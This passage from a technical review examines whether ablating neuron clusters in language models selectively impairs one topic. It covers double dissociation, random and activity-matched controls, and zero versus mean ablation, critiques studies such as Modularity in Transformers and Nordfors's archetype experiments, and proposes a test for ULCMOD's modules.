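Removing the French neuron harmed predictions on French text and little else, which meets two basic requirements of a topic test. We don't know whether removing one of ULCMOD's modules would have a similarly selective effect, because Yu and colleagues report no ablation. Liu and colleagues masked functional networks, and Shilov and colleagues tested small communities for necessity and sufficiency, but neither group checked whether a model loses one topic and keeps the others. Most tests that do check this use neurons chosen with labels.

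### What a convincing test needs

Suppose removing a coding cluster lowers accuracy by 30 points on code and 10 on poetry. The cluster looks specific to code, but code may just be more fragile, since one wrong bracket can break a program. If removing a poetry cluster lowers accuracy by 15 points on code and 5 on poetry, then both removals hurt code three times as much as poetry, and they differ only in how much damage they do.

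Neuropsychologists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation. As *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) puts it for subspaces (combinations of neurons' activity), removing A must selectively impair one task, and removing B must selectively impair the other. Let $L(C,t)$ be the loss of performance on topic $t$ after we remove cluster $C$. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with topics $a$ and $b$, the important comparisons are

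$$L(A,a) > L(B,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad L(B,b) > L(A,b)$$

If switching off the clusters caused only general damage, the more damaging one would cause the greater loss on both topics, so the two inequalities couldn't both hold. The invented clusters fail this test because switching off the coding cluster harms poetry more than switching off the poetry cluster does. Losses on unrelated topics should also be small.

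Disabling a random set of neurons shows how much harm comes from removing any neurons. The set should have the same number of neurons in each layer as the cluster. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) used such a control for 5,228 neurons linked to grammar, 1.1 per cent of the model's total. Disabling the grammar neurons changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.6 per cent for random neurons. Several random sets are better than one, because a single set may include or miss a critical neuron by chance. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) uses five random sets.

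The controls should also be about as active as the cluster, because very active neurons may matter for every subject. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that setting the 1 per cent of neurons with the highest average activation to zero lowered medical performance by 20 per cent, and removing the top 5 per cent lowered it by 62.6 per cent. These drops can't by themselves support the paper's conclusion that a small subset of neurons carries important medical information, since performance on other subjects might have fallen too.

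### Why zero can cause general damage

Write a neuron's activation as $m_i + d_i$, where $m_i$ is its mean over many texts and $d_i$ is its deviation at the current token. Setting a group of neurons $S$ in one layer to zero removes

$$\sum_{i\in S} m_i v_i + \sum_{i\in S} d_i v_i$$

from the layer's output. The first sum is the same at every token of every text. The later layers developed during training with this constant present, so removing it can harm all topics. Mean ablation sets each neuron to $m_i$ instead, which removes only the second sum.

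Suppose a neuron's activation is 4.1 on code and 3.9 on everything else. Zeroing the neuron lowers its activation by about 4 on every text, but mean ablation changes it by only 0.1. ULCMOD's z-scores don't show a neuron's general activation level, so a module may include many neurons like this one.

Mean ablation sets neurons to values that are individually typical but may never occur together in the model. The mean also depends on the texts used to compute it. If most of them are code, mean ablation will preserve much of a neuron's usual activity on code.

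Replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with their means often give similar results. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, by Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, compares the two methods on randomly chosen units in the attention layers of Mistral 7B. Replacing the activations of half of these units lowered next-token accuracy from 60.1 per cent to 48.0 with zeros and 49.7 with means. Using each unit's most common value gave 51.3, while values taken from random strings of characters gave 27.0. Most of these units have activations centred on zero, which would explain why zeros and means did about equally well. Feed-forward neurons may behave differently.

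Setting neurons to zero can also have too weak an effect. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found that zeroing language-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B didn't have the required effect, and used −1 instead. Mistral-Nemo needed −2.5. But a negative activation adds the opposite of the neuron's output vector, so it does more than remove the neuron's contribution.

### Tests on neurons chosen with labels

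Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, ran an early test by subject on the feed-forward neurons of Mistral 7B. They ranked neurons by the ratio of their average absolute activation on one kind of text to that on general text. The printed formula has this ratio upside down, apparently by mistake. They then removed the top neurons until next-token accuracy on the chosen text had fallen by about 20 per cent, which meant removing 3.4 per cent of the neurons on average.

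The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of the original:

| Text | Physics neurons removed | Biology neurons removed | Code neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 79 | 98 | 96 |
| Biology | 98 | 78 | 99 |
| Code | 99 | 100 | 78 |

The method is designed to produce the drops on the diagonal, so the finding is how little the other scores fell. All three pairs of subjects show a double dissociation, meaning that removing either subject's cluster mainly harms performance on that subject and not the other. The effect sometimes carried over to exam questions. Removing the neurons associated with PubMed Central's biomedical papers lowered accuracy on professional medicine questions to 65 per cent of its original level.

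Other sets were less specific. Removing the neurons for philosophy papers left 78 per cent of the accuracy on philosophy but only 44 per cent on European Parliament proceedings. The proceedings are in many languages, so one possible explanation is that some of the philosophy texts weren't in English and the set included language neurons.

The researchers also selected neurons in an untrained Mistral with random weights. The overlaps between its neuron lists were surprisingly similar to those in the trained model. Similar texts produce similar activity even without training, so overlap between lists is much weaker evidence of learned organisation than the ablation results are.

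Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, tested seven models on law, medicine, mathematics, physical common sense and translation. They ranked units in the attention and feed-forward layers by activation times gradient and set the top 0.5 per cent for each task to zero. Scores on that task usually fell close to zero, while removing the same number of random units usually lowered them far less.

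In Qwen3-8B, however, removing one task's neurons ruined nearly every task. Each task's list had 5,529 neurons, of which 316 were on all seven lists. When the researchers kept those 316, removing the rest mostly harmed only the task they came from. So less than 6 per cent of a set can turn harm to one task into harm to nearly all of them. A ULCMOD module could easily contain a few such neurons.

Scores near zero on the two-choice physical reasoning test also suggest, as in Liu and colleagues' masking experiments, that the models had stopped answering in the expected form. Even the untouched models had erratic scores. Gemma-3-12b scored 28.5 per cent on a Chinese law test when untouched and 51.6 per cent with random neurons switched off. It's hard to tell from such figures whether a model has lost its knowledge of law.

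The best evidence comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem, such as "86 + 15", had an alternative version with a different answer, such as "86 + 16". For each task, they found the 0.1 per cent of feed-forward neurons that contributed most, then tested those neurons on the other 45. Because they considered zeroing unreliable, they replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on the alternative version of the problem. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results.

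| Source of the neurons | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

These are averages over six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The difference held in both directions for every domain, as a double dissociation requires. The other domains' neurons are also a better control than random neurons, because the researchers chose the same number for each domain by the same method.

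The overall average drops, 25.9 per cent within domains and 2.5 per cent across them, somewhat overstate the effect for a typical domain, because formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and so supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally gives a within-domain drop of about 19 per cent. Some tasks are also closely related, such as the same arithmetic in digits and in words, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a prompt template. Han and colleagues report that similar wording doesn't fully explain the overlap between neurons, but shared formats may still add to the effect. The domains are also kinds of reasoning that the researchers chose in advance, rather than topics that a method discovered.

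*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) removed sets closer in size to ULCMOD's modules, setting the top 10 per cent of neurons for one domain to zero in six models. Removing the set for Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered scores on two Chinese exams to between 24 and 47 per cent, where 24 per cent is about what guessing would give. Removing the same number of unimportant neurons had little effect. The domain sets therefore matter, but they included neurons shared with other domains, so a large drop on the matching exam doesn't show that they are specific to that domain.

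### Silencing a topic or an abstract pattern

In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) tried to separate a text's topic from its archetype, Nordfors's term for an abstract relationship that recurs in many fields, such as the tipping point or "winner takes all". The experiment used Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 1.1 million feed-forward neurons.

Each topic or pattern has a set of 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4 per cent of the total. Nordfors formed each set by ranking the neurons in each layer by their contribution and taking them from the top until they carried about half of the topic's or pattern's weight. He then set these neurons to zero at every token of the text and the answer, and asked the model to name the text's pattern and subject. An automatic comparison checked whether each answer still named the same thing as the untouched model's answer.

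One text describes an ecosystem that holds together until stress reaches a critical load. Species start to behave collectively at that point, extinctions cascade, and a degraded state takes over. The model's answers were:

| Neurons silenced | Pattern named | Subject named |
|---|---|---|
| None | Critical transition | Ecosystem resilience |
| Tipping point | The Dunning-Kruger effect | Ecological nonsense |
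| Ecology | Critical phenomenon | Biophysics |

Nordfors counts this as a success in both directions, but the model's explanations suggest wider damage. With the tipping-point neurons silenced, the model described the passage as confident writing about nonsensical concepts and said the terminology doesn't exist in real ecology. The untouched model had understood the same passage. The word "ecological" is also weak evidence that the topic survived, because the passage mentions ecosystems and ecologists.

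With the ecology neurons switched off, the model misquoted "biodiversity" as "biodity" and treated "species" and "ecologists" as corrupted versions of "particles" and "physicists". The model may have lost the topic of ecology, since the words it misread belong to that field.

The second text explains legislative gridlock by comparing politicians to grains that pour or jam. Silencing the tipping-point neurons changed the pattern from "jamming transition" to "metaphorical analogy" but left the subject as political science. Silencing the politics neurons changed the subject to the physics of amorphous solids. Nordfors counts the pattern as preserved in this case, though it became "glass transition". The comparison with grains may have made this mistake more likely.

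Nordfors shows the effect of silencing a topic for only these two texts. An appendix gives twelve more with only the pattern silenced, and some of the changes are small, though a yes-or-no verdict makes them look like complete losses. For a passage about hiding applicants' names from a telescope committee, the answer changed from "precommitment" to "double-blind review", which the passage does describe. For one about preprint servers, it changed from "network effects" to "self-feeding loop", a phrase from the passage.

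The random controls had at least as many neurons in every layer as the real sets, but Nordfors didn't match them for activity. Silencing them left both answers intact on all twelve texts in the appendix. Silencing the neurons for a different pattern was a better control, and it left the original pattern in place on the ten English texts. General damage therefore probably doesn't explain all of the lost patterns.

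The argument depends on showing that silencing a pattern's neurons can remove the pattern and leave the topic intact. We can't tell how often this works, because neither the main text nor the appendices give a success rate. Nordfors wrote the test texts, ran the test on all of them and then chose which cases to show, so the 14 published cases could come from 20 texts or from 500. Silencing the neurons removed the pattern on most texts, but it was "less common" for the topic to stay intact as well.

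The sets also overlap. Nordfors reports that most neurons contribute to several patterns, topics and languages, but gives no figure. Two random sets of 45,000 neurons each would share about 1,800. The paper comes with the sets, so other researchers could compare the actual overlap with that number and silence the shared and unshared neurons separately.

Nordfors doesn't say in the paper how each neuron's contribution was measured, so we can't assume the sets were found without labels. The evidence suggests that labels were used, because the test texts combine selected patterns with selected topics, and Nordfors describes languages, topics and patterns as the three families "we fitted".

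The same undisclosed method produced maps of 30 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In these maps, language is strongest in the outermost layers, topics are further in, and abstract patterns are in the middle. In the Gemma 4 models, this order appears only within the first few layers, and the later layers show little sign of topics or patterns. In OLMo-2-7B, the bands of layers for topics and patterns had formed after 51 billion of the 3,896 billion training tokens.

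Language's position in the outer layers is consistent with ULCMOD's Non-English 2 module, which has most of its neurons in the early and late layers. But Nordfors scales each signal to its own strongest neurons, so the maps show where each signal peaks, not which signal is strongest in a given layer. Nobody can check the order independently without the method, and the silencing experiment covers only one of the 30 models.

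### A test for ULCMOD's modules

Researchers could run a much stronger test on the ten modules of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have about 53,000 neurons each.

1. **Sort new texts.** Assign each of the 1,400 held-out texts to the module whose neurons are most active on it, and leave out close calls.
2. **Choose the neurons.** Rank each module's neurons by how much more active they are on its own texts than on others. Remove the top 1,000, then 5,000, then 20,000, so that every module loses the same number.
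3. **Use mean ablation.** Set each neuron to its mean activation, giving every group of texts equal weight. Keep the signs, although ULCMOD's matrix discards them, and repeat the test with zeros.
4. **Measure the damage.** Record how much the prediction loss per token rises on the dataset's answers. This can detect a small effect spread over many words. The result is a ten-by-ten table, with a row for each module removed and a column for each group of texts.
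5. **Compare with random sets.** For each module, draw 199 sets from the other modules with the same number of neurons in each layer and similar average activity. Compare the rise on the module's own texts, minus the average rise on other texts.
6. **Check the pairs.** Test both inequalities for all 45 pairs of modules.

If a module were no different from its random sets, it would have a 1 in 200 chance of having the largest difference of the 200. If this were true of all ten modules, the chance that at least one would have the largest difference in its own comparison would be at most 5 per cent.

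Removing whole modules would make the controls harder to build. If a module had 12,000 of a layer's 18,944 neurons, the controls could draw on only the 6,944 neurons in that layer that belong to other modules.

For the Information Retrieval module, the test texts should also include long factual questions and short requests for stories. If removing the module makes the model worse at factual questions of any length, the module's name is reasonable. If the model gets worse at short requests of any kind, the module has more to do with length than with topic. If removing the module does no more harm than removing random sets of neurons, averaging over tokens may have created the module.

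Finally, one could remove the 5,000 neurons in each module with the weakest preference for its texts. Many of these neurons may be there only for balance. If removing them harms performance on the module's topic no more than removing random neurons does, there is little reason to count them as part of its cluster.
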